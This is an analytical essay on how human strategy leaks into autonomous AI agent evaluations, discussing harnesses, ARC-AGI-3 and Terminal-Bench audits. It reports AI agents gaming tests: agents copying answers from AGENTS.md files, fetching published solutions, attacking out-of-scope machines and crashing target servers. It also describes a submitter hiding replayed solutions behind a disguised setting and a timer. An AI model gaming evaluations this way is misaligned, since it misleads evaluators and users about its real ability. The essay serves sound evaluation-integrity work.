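# Keeping Human Strategy out of Autonomous Agent Evaluations, and Whether Tax Anti-Avoidance Tests Can Define Unaided Performance

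## What an autonomous run is meant to show, and how human strategy gets into it

An autonomous agent evaluation gives an AI system a task, lets it work without human direction, and reports how well it did. That report can be wrong, as happened on Terminal-Bench, a public test of AI agents at a computer's command line. An entry called ForgeCode began by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several cases its agent downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. These attempts counted as the agent's own passes until the organisers rescored them to zero, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*.

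Most cases are less blatant. Someone who knows how to solve the task writes a tip into the instructions, builds a tool that does the difficult step, or helps when the agent gets stuck. This is strategy leakage, in which human knowledge of how to solve the task reaches an agent and the evaluator presents the result as the agent's own.

### The parts of an evaluation

A model is a trained network that takes in text or images and produces text. It cannot open a file or press a button on its own. An agent is a model that acts in steps towards a goal, using tools or a game or computer interface. The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible. It assembles the prompt, passes on the model's chosen actions, returns the results, and controls when to retry or stop.

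*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into four parts. The system prompt holds standing instructions and strategic guidance. Sub-agents are helpers for particular jobs, such as planning a battle in a game. Skills are reusable routines, either written advice or runnable code. Memory is a lasting store of facts and strategies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" more narrowly, for the loop that calls the model, and calls the prompt and tool descriptions "scaffolding". The wider sense is more useful here because any of the four parts can contain human knowledge.

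A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of grading them. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on the second version of the command-line benchmark, describes 89 tasks, each with its own computer environment, a human-written solution, and tests that check the agent's work. A run is one attempt at a task. The score summarises the runs, often as the share that passed, and evaluators usually repeat each task because a model's output varies between attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, states that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

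### Three routes for human strategy

The design of the harness is the broadest route for human strategy to enter a run. In 2025 an independent software engineer had Google's Gemini model play Pokémon Blue on a live stream. His project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), lists a helper agent called the Boulder Puzzle Strategist, which he added for the boulder puzzles in one late area of the game. The helper was only another copy of Gemini reasoning in text, and Gemini could sometimes solve the puzzles without it, but a person had noticed where the agent was weak and decided to add a specialist.

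Human strategy can also enter a run through stored files. Pilot, a Terminal-Bench entry from the company QuantFlow, uploaded each task's folder of tests during its agent's set-up; its makers say this was an accident. Nobody has to create such a file on purpose. In the experiments behind *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent in one run read another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database, and agents twice left unprompted notes addressed to "future runs". Agents wrote that material, but a person's notes would reach a run in the same way.

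Human strategy can also enter through hints and repairs during the run. The Pokémon developer once told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get an item called the Lift Key. He did not regard this as cheating, writing that the hint concerned a bug in the game and that his other interventions had improved Gemini's general reasoning without giving directions for particular places. He also asked readers not to treat the project as a benchmark. Because of the hint, Gemini cannot be said to have finished that first run alone, though the hint does little to weaken a claim that it can play Pokémon with some support.

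These routes overlap. Karten and colleagues, who include members of the Pokémon project, describe people watching the stream and rewriting the system prompt and built-in tools in response to what they saw. Each repair becomes part of the harness, so someone who inspects only the final harness may mistake the repair for part of the original design.

### Two problems that look similar

Strategy leakage is easy to confuse with training contamination, in which a model's training data contains the test's answers. *Glasseek* (2026), a paper on agents that search the web, calls training contamination "internal leakage" and includes evidence and solution patterns picked up in training as well as answers. It reserves "external leakage" for an agent that retrieves the answers during the test.

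The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds puzzle benchmarks, reports a sign of contamination in Gemini 3 in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its testers gave the model grids of integers without naming the benchmark or explaining that each integer stood for a colour. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the benchmark's own code. This is strong evidence that the model had seen this kind of puzzle, but much weaker evidence of how many points it gained from the exposure.

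Contamination is in the model itself and stays there from test to test, whereas strategy leakage is in the material around the model, so an evaluator can delete the offending prompt or file and run the test again. The Pokémon project included a borderline case. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini criticised the play and offered a "walkthrough" of what to do next. The text came from what Gemini had learned in training, and the developer had considered using an outside walkthrough but rejected it as unfair. The advice was therefore the model's own knowledge, though hardly a discovery, but it was the developer who decided to have a critic provide it every 25 turns.

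The other lookalike is an agent that cheats on its own initiative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated network. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, though none had been prompted to. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines outside the exercise. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models were tested and that one of them, GPT-5.4, tried to cheat 14.1% of the time.

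Successful cheating looks much rarer than attempted cheating. Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation searched their centre's old evaluation logs for tasks that a model had solved by cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports lower bounds of 0.3% on one set of hacking challenges and 4.8% on another, where models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

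Cheating and strategy leakage both spoil a score, but different parties are responsible. Terminal-Bench's rules reflect this difference. An attempt scores zero if the model finds a loophole by itself, but the organisers remove the whole submission if the submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent task-specific information. ForgeCode falls between these two cases because the entry had a built-in step for writing an instruction file, but the agent filled the file with answers.

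### Why "no human contribution" cannot be the standard

No run could meet a rule that barred all human contribution. People wrote most of the text the model learned from, chose how to train it, and built the tools it uses. They also wrote the task and the tests used for grading.

Even a harness designed to be bare contains help. Karten and colleagues use a "minimalist" one as their baseline for Pokémon, with no helpers, memory or stored skills. It still gives the agent a text map of the visible part of the screen, because current models are poor at judging space from pictures. The map contains no walkthrough or route-finding, and a human player could read everything in it off the screen. Whether the map matters depends on what the result is supposed to prove. A run that uses it can still show that the agent can plan its way through a long game, but can't show that the agent can find its way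 by sight.

So the evaluator needs a written claim that states what the result is meant to show, about which system and under which conditions. Performance is unaided, relative to that claim, when no aid supplied the ability that the claim credits to the agent. Under this definition, people may contribute a great deal as long as they do not contribute the ability being tested. The word "supplied" is hard to apply, because a nudge, a tool and a finished answer all supply something. Tax law has long dealt with a similar problem in arrangements that follow the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose, so its tests are worth trying here.

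### Chollet's answer

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, addressed the same difficulty in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill by supplying enough prior knowledge or training data. Skill has to be judged against what the system started with and how much practice it had. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. *ARC-AGI*, the foundation's explanation of its benchmark, says that if a system has extensive task-specific knowledge that a human test-taker lacks, its score measures "the developer's cleverness in encoding that knowledge".

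The usual test of generalisation is whether a system can handle a case it has not encountered before. Chollet saw that a system can pass this test using its author's knowledge. For example, a programmer could study a maze and code the turns into a program, which would then solve the maze on its first attempt. Chollet therefore set a stricter standard, developer-aware generalization, which is the ability to handle tasks that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. For an agent, "developer" has to include whoever built the harness. ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's newest benchmark, applies this standard to unfamiliar games. One handcrafted harness there raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another.

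The standard suits claims about coping with new problems but is too strict for many others. No Gemini playthrough of Pokémon Blue could meet it, even without human intervention, because the model had learned about the game in training and the developer had known it for years. A company that wants an agent to process refunds does not care whether the agent's makers were already familiar with refunds. The standard is also hard to verify because it depends on what particular people knew, which outsiders can seldom establish unless the tasks were secret.

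### Who relies on the distinction

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, observe that people read the same score as a fact about the model, as a sign of the field's progress, and as a guide to what an agent will do in use. They argue that only the last reading is well defined, because a score reflects the model and the harness together.

The choice of harness complicates comparisons between models. On Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1, with entries from May and June 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's own harness and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Anthropic's. When both models ran in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's harness, Claude led with 80.4% to GPT-5.5's 78.2%. Both gaps are small enough to be noise, so the leaderboard does not show which model is better.

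If scores rise because engineers keep adding strategy for a known set of tasks, forecasters will see a trend that partly reflects the engineers' work and will not carry over to a field where nobody has done that work. People who assess danger often want to know whether a model could carry out an attack for someone who lacks the skill. A result that depended on undisclosed hints from an expert would overstate that risk.

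An evaluation can also mislead by giving the agent too little help. Zhang and colleagues cite results on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, the product that Anthropic's customers use. That 9.5-point gain is larger than the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standardised harness. It does not prove that human strategy leaked into the run. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) points out that extra guidance, more computation, limits on the agent's actions and chances to repair mistakes can all affect success, and only some of these carry human knowledge of the task.

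A minimal harness also doesn't always hide much of what a model can do. Karten and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% of the milestones in Pokémon Emerald with a minimalist harness and 100% with one that it improved as it played. The richer harness mainly saved money, lowering the median cost from $215 to $130. The much weaker Flash-Lite model did worse with the richer harness than without it.

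An evaluator cannot know in advance which of these patterns will hold, and for a dangerous ability an error in either direction is serious. A model that fails a hacking test without tools or memory may pass it once a user spends an afternoon setting them up. The boundary between the model and its harness also moves over time. People outside OpenAI first prompted GPT-3 to reason step by step, and OpenAI later built that technique into its o1 model.

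## Fixing the claim first and building the harness to match it

An evaluator can decide what a score is for before the first scored run, even though they may not know yet whether the harness will inflate the score or hide an ability. That is the time to write the claim, because an evaluator who already has a good score is tempted to attach it to whichever claim sounds best, and the harness may not fit that claim.

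A usable claim specifies the system (including the model version, reasoning setting and harness), the ability credited to it, the tasks, and conditions such as tools, memory, budget and number of attempts. One example is "This model, at its highest reasoning setting and with no tools except its own notes, can work out the rules of games that neither it nor its harness's builders have seen, in about as many moves as a first-time human player." Under this claim, the builder may give the model somewhere to keep notes but may not write any of them. "This model can play unfamiliar games" is too vague to settle such questions.

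### Four claims that need different harnesses

| Claim | Harness it needs | Help that would spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Common interface: model A does better than model B under the same conditions | One fixed harness for both, with the same prompt, tools and budget | Tuning the harness for either model |
| Product: users of this agent can expect this level of performance | The product as sold, at a stated version and with its usual settings | Anything a customer would not have |
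| Best help: the model can reach this level with all the help available | The strongest harness the evaluator can build or find, including expert advice | A finished answer, which leaves the model nothing to do |
| First contact: the system can cope with a task it has never met | A general harness, complete before its builders see the test tasks | Preparation for the test tasks, or for others very like them |

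People who assess danger usually need the best-help claim, though its result is only a lower limit because somebody may later build a better harness. A company choosing an agent for its staff needs the product claim. Forecasters who want to know how AI will handle new fields need the first-contact claim, which requires developer-aware generalization. A shared interface can suit the way one company trained its model and handicap another's, so the common-interface claim is not necessarily neutral, even though it looks the most neutral of the four. This problem led to a public dispute over the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3.

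### What ARC-AGI-3 set out to measure

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. Scores depend on how few actions the player takes as well as on success. If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and a model needs 100, the model's efficiency is a tenth, and the scoring formula squares that to give 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

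In its paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation wrote that its purpose was not to measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for the benchmark. It wanted the equivalent of a person walking into its testing centre with no briefing. The official test therefore offered no tools and used a five-sentence prompt. The first two sentences are "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The other three ask for an action and explain that the model's whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so it can keep notes there.

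The foundation wanted to exclude two kinds of overfitting, in which a system fits certain examples so closely that success on them stops predicting success elsewhere. Task-specific overfitting occurs when someone who knows the public games trains or configures an agent and then tests it on those same games. Domain-specific overfitting is broader and occurs when a developer prepares the agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, by training it on similar games or writing suitable strategies into the harness.

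The foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games secret, which protects against task-specific overfitting. It uses half of these, the "semi-private" games, to test companies' models over the internet, and the other half for its competition. Secrecy does much less against domain-specific overfitting, because general advice about puzzle games would help even on games its author had never seen. The foundation therefore also restricted the harness.

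To show how little a public score can mean, the foundation released a "harness" that has no ability to play but scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying a human's moves. The foundation decided never to report public-game scores on its official leaderboard.

### The Duke harness

A second demonstration is harder to interpret. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One was the Duke harness, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but left it at 0.0% on another game, BP35.

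The researchers built the harness on three other games, so TR87 and BP35 were both new to them. The harness helped enormously with one and did nothing for the other, which shows uneven transfer. The foundation called this clear evidence that success on games the builders have seen does not carry over to games they have not, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* also described it as a contrast between a known game and an unfamiliar one. These two scores don't support the foundation's stronger conclusion, though it may have others that do.

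It is also unclear which part of the harness helped. The foundation's paper credits "the right handcrafted strategy". When ARC Prize later announced competition prizes, it compared the Duke harness to one in which the model plays by writing and running Python code. Some of the 97.1% may therefore reflect a general tool, with the model supplying the strategy.

### Symbolica's 36% and the word "general"

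*From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the AI company Symbolica on the benchmark's first day, reports a score of 36.08%, far higher than any on the official leaderboard. The score was for Opus 4.6 running in Agentica, Symbolica's toolkit for building agents. The agent finished 7 of the 25 public games and 113 of 182 levels, at a cost of $1,005. Its scores varied as widely as those of the Duke harness, with 69.21% on TR87 and 0.22% on BP35.

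Symbolica compared this with Opus 4.6 without Agentica, which scored 0.25% at a cost of $8,900. The comparison is weak because the reasoning settings differed and the two scores probably come from different games. The Decoder reported the same 0.25% as the model's official score at launch, and official scores come from hidden games.

The argument that followed was about whether the harness was general. In the Hacker News thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, lairv relayed the authors' statement that it was not specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. A former Agentica developer, writing as cxdorn, distinguished the toolkit from Symbolica's use of it, saying that the toolkit suits any application but that each application needs its own interface and instructions on how best to use it.

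On that account both sides could be right. Agentica may be general, but the agent in this run also received prompts that people had written for these games, and the claim has to cover everything the agent received. According to cxdorn, the aim was a simple interface "short of telling the agent any solutions". If so, the harness avoided the crudest task-specific help but still met the foundation's definition of domain-specific overfitting. The 36% is reasonable evidence of what Opus 4.6 could do on the public games with a day's worth of help, but not of how it would do on a kind of game that nobody had prepared it for.

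### OpenAI's objection

Other critics disliked the restriction itself. In *momom2's shortform*, a series of forum posts, momom2 compared it to forbidding step-by-step reasoning on the first ARC benchmark. According to The Decoder, Chollet answered such complaints by arguing that ordinary people solve these games without special instructions or tools, so a general intelligence should not need them either.

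That is a good reason to exclude handwritten strategy but not memory, because the people in the testing centre could remember what they had just been thinking. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) showed that its models could not do so in the official harness. Two of the company's staff had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8%. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once this history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

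OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, summarises a long history so the model can continue from the summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

The published figures combine the two settings, so they do not show how much each contributed. The games were also public before the model's release, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that GPT-5.6 Sol may have been trained on them. But the model would have had that advantage under both harnesses, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Neither setting contains human advice about the games, so the most natural reading is that OpenAI removed a handicap.

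OpenAI recommended these settings for comparing models because they match what people use in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. That reason supports a product claim, but it does not refute a common-interface claim, which requires every model to face the same conditions. However, the foundation had also presented its leaderboard as a test of first contact, and a harness that erases the model's reasoning after each move is a bad choice for that purpose. By describing the official test as using no harness, the foundation obscured the fact that erasing this reasoning was a design choice.

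### Two labelled conditions

In September 2026 the foundation answered by reporting two conditions under separate labels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness adds the company's own features for managing memory, which for OpenAI means retained reasoning and compaction. The best scores for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games were 62.7% and 99.9%. Those two figures come from different reasoning settings, so it is fairer to compare scores at the same setting:

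| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter raised the score by 35.9 points at the maximum setting and 80.5 at the low one. Differences within the right-hand column mean little, because each score comes from a single run, as ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* explains. But the gap between the columns is large at every setting, and it appears on games that OpenAI could not have practised on. This supports OpenAI's July objection more strongly than the company's own experiment did.

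The gap had not closed by December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% with the adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Standard ranking with 81.2%, so it is fair to call it the best of these models through that interface. The ranking is much less useful for choosing between the companies' products, because the adapter added about 30 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score and almost 48 to Gemini 4 Argon's.

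### The Strands run

By then, developers of other harnesses were also reporting near-perfect scores. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the makers of the open-source toolkit Strands Agents, compares their score using Claude Opus 5 with the model's official 30.16%. Their program saved the current board as text in one file and added it to a running log in another. Opus searched the log, wrote scripts to test its ideas, and put its next moves in a third file for the program to carry out. Opus wrote 734 scripts across 25 games.

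The public set is the only part of the benchmark with 25 games, so the 99.95% almost certainly comes from games that anyone can study. It is also unclear whether the difference in games would raise or lower the score. The foundation's paper described the public games as materially easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize now expects higher scores on the semi-private games than on the public ones.

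The post also goes too far in describing the harness as the same minimal one "that developers ship to production every day". The basic loop may be the same, but the published code takes its tools from a research design that *PRO-LONG* (2026) tested on ARC-AGI-3 itself and on the dungeon game NetHack. The result is impressive evidence for a best-help claim about the public games, but it would support a product claim only if customers received those tools and instructions as standard.

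NVIDIA was more careful about a similar result. Its coding agent, AVO, completed all 183 levels of the public games with Opus 5 and scored 100%. NVIDIA disclosed that the games were public and cautioned that the gap between this score and the official score of about 30% did not measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning setting, agent system and test conditions all differed. The same caution applies to the 70-point gap in the Strands post.

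### Helping an agent remember and telling it what to do

These cases suggest a working distinction between aids that let a model use what it worked out itself and aids that tell it what to do. To apply it, the evaluator can check where each useful piece of information the agent sees came from. The aid only preserved the information if it came from the game or the agent's own thinking during the run, but supplied it if a person knew it before the run began.

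*PRO-LONG* is a clear example of preserving. The harness logs every observation, action and outcome without selecting the important ones, and the agent decides what to search for. The replay harness is at the other extreme, with a person supplying every move. Reki, an entry that won second place in a round of the foundation's competition in June 2026, is closer to the replay harness than it may look. According to ARC Prize, Reki's fixed rules steer exploratory clicks towards small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons. The rules don't mention any particular game or solve any level, but they contain a person's idea of how to explore, which is one of the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests.

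The distinction is harder to apply to tools. When the foundation ran Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, the model could execute code. In a maze game it wrote a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols as it encountered them. Astra came up with these programs, but a person had decided to let it run code. ARC Prize treats such scores as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no such tools, which seems right for a comparison with people. The code tool only slightly weakens the evidence that Astra can discover the rules of a game, but it removes most of the evidence that Astra can plan a long route without running code.

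The way a harness presents the game raises a similar problem. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes that a harness can show the model images, grids of symbols, summaries of objects, or lists of what changed, and that the benchmark does not specify which to use. An agent given a plain grid has to interpret it without help, whereas a summary of objects already groups the cells and a list of changes shows the agent where to look.

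Some automatic prompts are compatible with the claim being made, and others are not. If Opus failed to write its file of moves, the Strands program reminded it to do so and repeated the required format, which is harmless for almost any claim. NVIDIA's agent has a supervisor that watches for unproductive loops and can redirect the agent towards other strategies. No person intervenes, but an evaluator who claimed that the agent sustained independent work would be crediting it with the supervisor's work. The evaluator could make that claim for the whole system, including the supervisor, but not for Opus 5 alone.

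Sometimes an evaluator cannot trace where information came from. The foundation cannot see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves for OpenAI's models, so it has to trust that this reasoning contains only what the model worked out during the game. Preparation can also be trained into a model that writes all its own notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. Its agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Nobody trained the model on the test games, but one submission switched after six hours to a version with extra reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards success. An evaluator who read only the agents' files would not learn of that training.

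Selection can fit a harness to the tasks even when nobody writes task knowledge into it. Suppose a developer tries fifty general-looking harnesses on the same 25 games and keeps the best. The winning prompt may contain no advice about any game, but the developer chose it for its results on those games. Reading the prompt would not reveal this, so the evaluator has to test the harness on new tasks.

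### From the claim to the scored run

1. **Write the claim.** State the system, the ability, the tasks and the conditions, and date the statement before the first scored run. If two claims matter, plan two runs with separate labels, as the foundation eventually did.

2. **List the aids.** Include prompts, tools, stored files, helper agents and the format in which the agent sees the task. Include what the harness removes, since the foundation's harness did its damage by discarding things. Beside each aid, note who supplied it and whether it provides any of the ability in the claim. If it does, remove the aid or rewrite the claim.

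3. **Build on one set of tasks.** The researchers behind the Duke harness had three games to work with. Keep a record of every task that the builders have seen, including any they have watched someone else attempt.

4. **Freeze the system.** Fix the model version, prompts, code, tools, retry rules and budget, and then check that the run kept to them. The foundation's policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000, but each of the twelve Astra runs in the table above cost more than $17,000.

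5. **Test on another set.** Use tasks that the builders have not seen, and report every one of them, because an average would have hidden the split between TR87 and BP35. Comparing the gain on the two sets then shows how much of the help transfers. The sets should be equally difficult if possible. For outside submissions on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize accepts a difference of up to 15 points between public and semi-private scores, which leaves room for a good deal of overfitting. If the builders study the failures and change the harness, those tasks join the building set and the next test needs new ones. An evaluator who has run out of unseen tasks can still publish the score, but only as a claim about those tasks with that harness.

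## Checking memory files, skill files and instruction files

Freezing a harness also freezes any text stored in it, so an evaluator needs to read that text first. An instruction file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, gives standing advice about a project. Harnesses often keep an agent's skills and memory in files too.

These files all have ordinary uses. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public code repositories with an instruction file, and *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections. Banning such files would make many evaluations unlike real use, so the evaluator has to check what they contain.

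### How stored text reaches an agent

Many harnesses copy an instruction file into the system prompt, so the agent has it before its first action. With skills, the agent usually sees only each skill's name and a short description until it decides to load the rest. Some harnesses search a store of text and add whatever resembles the current task to the prompt. An agent or its harness can also save memory notes at the end of one attempt, which are then read at the start of the next.

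A solution is easiest to overlook in stored text, because it can be a single line among pages of installation advice. Someone who reviews only the harness's code will not find it. The published trace, the record of what the agent did and wrote, may not show it either, because traces often omit text that the harness loaded into the system prompt. Readers then see only that the agent got the right answer very quickly.

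The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a Princeton University project that compares agents across many benchmarks. In its test on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), a retrieval fault put full solutions into the prompt for 107 of the 307 problems. An evaluator who checked only what people had typed into the prompt would have missed this.

### Pilot and OB-1

The simplest of three cases from 2026 is Pilot, a Terminal-Bench 2 entry whose set-up step uploaded each task's folder of tests. Its agent read the test files in 415 of 429 runs. These files show what the grader will check, which for some tasks amounts to the answer. QuantFlow, which submitted Pilot, blamed code left over from its own automated testing. That may well be true, and it affects how much to blame the company, but the score is invalid either way. Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

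OB-1, an agent from the company OpenBlock, is much harder to explain as an accident. The developer of a rival agent unpacked an archived copy of the software. *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench* (Monk Z, 2026) reports that it contained recordings of successful runs on 48 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The system prompt included an added instruction to read the recording for the current task and use it as guidance. A timer then delayed the finish so that the run took 0.8 to 1.5 times as long as the recorded one.

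Terminal-Bench describes these solutions as encrypted. According to Monk Z, the recordings were plain files, and OpenBlock had disguised only the setting that selected them. This setting looked like a model's name but was a coded string containing the names of the real model and the task, and an instruction to use a recording. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the software. Monk Z is a competitor but quotes the code at length, and OpenBlock apologised publicly after the organisers removed its entry, so there is little doubt about the main facts.

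The recordings were apparently of OB-1's own work, made between 24 February and 6 March 2026, and the entry appeared on the leaderboard on 7 March. An agent had therefore produced every step of the solutions. But somebody had kept the runs that passed, so each recording also showed the next agent which approach would satisfy the grader. On a benchmark with fixed tasks, an agent with this kind of memory recalls the solution to the same problem it is being tested on. Customers may still want such memory, and OpenBlock Labs' *#1 on Terminal Bench* (2025) advertises an agent that can recall solutions to similar problems in a customer's own software.

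The package also contained eight skill files, which Monk Z thinks would have been defensible if OpenBlock had disclosed them. That is reasonable for the file on Core War, a game in which small programs fight inside a simulated computer, because most of it is a general reference. It is a poor defence of the file for a task that required finding code to get past an HTML filter, because that file recommended the exact code.

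### ForgeCode's answers

ForgeCode is the hardest case because the investigators disagree about where its answers came from. In March 2026 it led the leaderboard with a pass rate of 81.8%. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues used an automated search to examine the 364 passing runs from its Claude Opus 4.6 entry. They confirmed that the agent had taken the answer from an AGENTS.md file in nine of them.

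Four of the nine came from a task that asked which model led a ranking for Scandinavian languages in August 2025. The agent searched public records but did not establish the answer. It then opened AGENTS.md and read that an earlier run had scored zero for naming the wrong model "instead of the expected GritLM/GritLM-7B". The agent submitted that name, then checked its work by searching for the name in the same file.

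The other five came from a task that supplied 10,000 rows of data and asked the agent to work out which variables influence which. In all five runs, the agent skipped the analysis and wrote down the correct six links, which it attributed to the "known correct DAG from guidelines" (a DAG is a diagram of such links). The evidence is less direct here because these traces do not include the text of the file, but the agent's explanation makes a lucky guess very unlikely.

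Removing the nine confirmed passes would lower ForgeCode's score by two points, to 79.8%. The auditors also estimated a larger drop, to 71.7%, which would have moved the entry from first place to fourteenth. For this estimate, they replaced the results of 110 passing traces that mentioned AGENTS.md or "project guidelines" with those of the next-best entry that used the same model.

That estimate could be wrong in either direction. Many of the 110 traces appear to involve ordinary advice, such as which software library to install, and the substitution also removes any legitimate advantages of ForgeCode's harness. On the other hand, an agent can use a file without mentioning it. Rerunning ForgeCode's harness with the files blanked would have been a better test.

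ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter — Until They Do (Part 1)* attributes a rise from about 25% to 78.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro to other changes, including stopping the agent from asking questions that nobody would answer, making it keep a task list, and loading skills suited to the type of task. ForgeCode's *Benchmarks Don't Matter — Until They Do (Part 2)* attributes the remaining gain partly to making the agent check its work before finishing. These changes probably account for much of the improvement, but neither post mentions AGENTS.md or explains how an expected answer got into a file.

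### Why provenance decides the verdict

Stein and colleagues concluded that the harness supplied the answers. The AGENTS.md files were not in the benchmark's repository or in the instructions for building its task environments, and ForgeCode loaded them automatically. But Terminal-Bench's organisers say that the agent downloaded the answers itself. Agents do fetch solutions unprompted. The same auditors examined 464 successful runs on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, and found that the agent had cheated in 16 of them, often by fetching a published solution.

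The wording of the language-ranking file supports the auditors' account. The file identified an earlier run and gave its score, its wrong answer and the expected answer, none of which an agent starting afresh would know. Some person or program had probably read the graded results of an earlier attempt and turned them into advice. Both accounts could still be true if that advice was online and the agent downloaded it, or if the files for different tasks had different origins. As far as the auditors know, nobody has published the files, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

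The penalty depends on who is to blame. The organisers blamed the agent, so ForgeCode lost only the affected runs. If they had accepted the auditors' account, Terminal-Bench's rules would have required them to remove the whole entry from the leaderboard.

How the solutions reached the agent also affects how far to trust the remaining runs. If the agent looked for solutions only when it got stuck, the runs where it did not look are still good evidence. If someone prepared files from earlier results, every run that loaded one is suspect, even if the trace contains no more than installation advice.

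### How much legitimate files can add

A large gain from a stored file does not prove that the file contains answers. Li and colleagues ran 87 tasks with and without human-written skill files. The writers had to prepare the files independently of the benchmark and provide expertise about a class of problems. Automatic checks rejected files that contained task-specific filenames, unexplained numbers, commands copied from the solution, or expected outputs. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, the files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, with gains from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

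For three of those combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before it attempted the task. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later made a similar comparison on 83 tasks with a newer model, and also included skills that another agent had optimised automatically.

| Harness and model | No skills | Change with self-written skills | Change with human-written skills | Change with optimised skills |
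|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | −8.1 points | +18.2 points | Not tested |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | −11.3 points | +19.7 points | Not tested |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | −11.5 points | +24.8 points | Not tested |
| Codex, GPT-6 Luna | 45.5% | −2.6 points | +10.9 points | +15.2 points |

The first three rows come from Li and colleagues, who discarded tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so their figures probably overstate how much a typical skill helps. Some of the most effective skills also explained the file formats that the tests required, which helps only customers who want the same formats. Self-written skills did badly because agents sometimes failed to find what they had written, used effort on writing skills that should have gone into the task, or followed their own bad advice.

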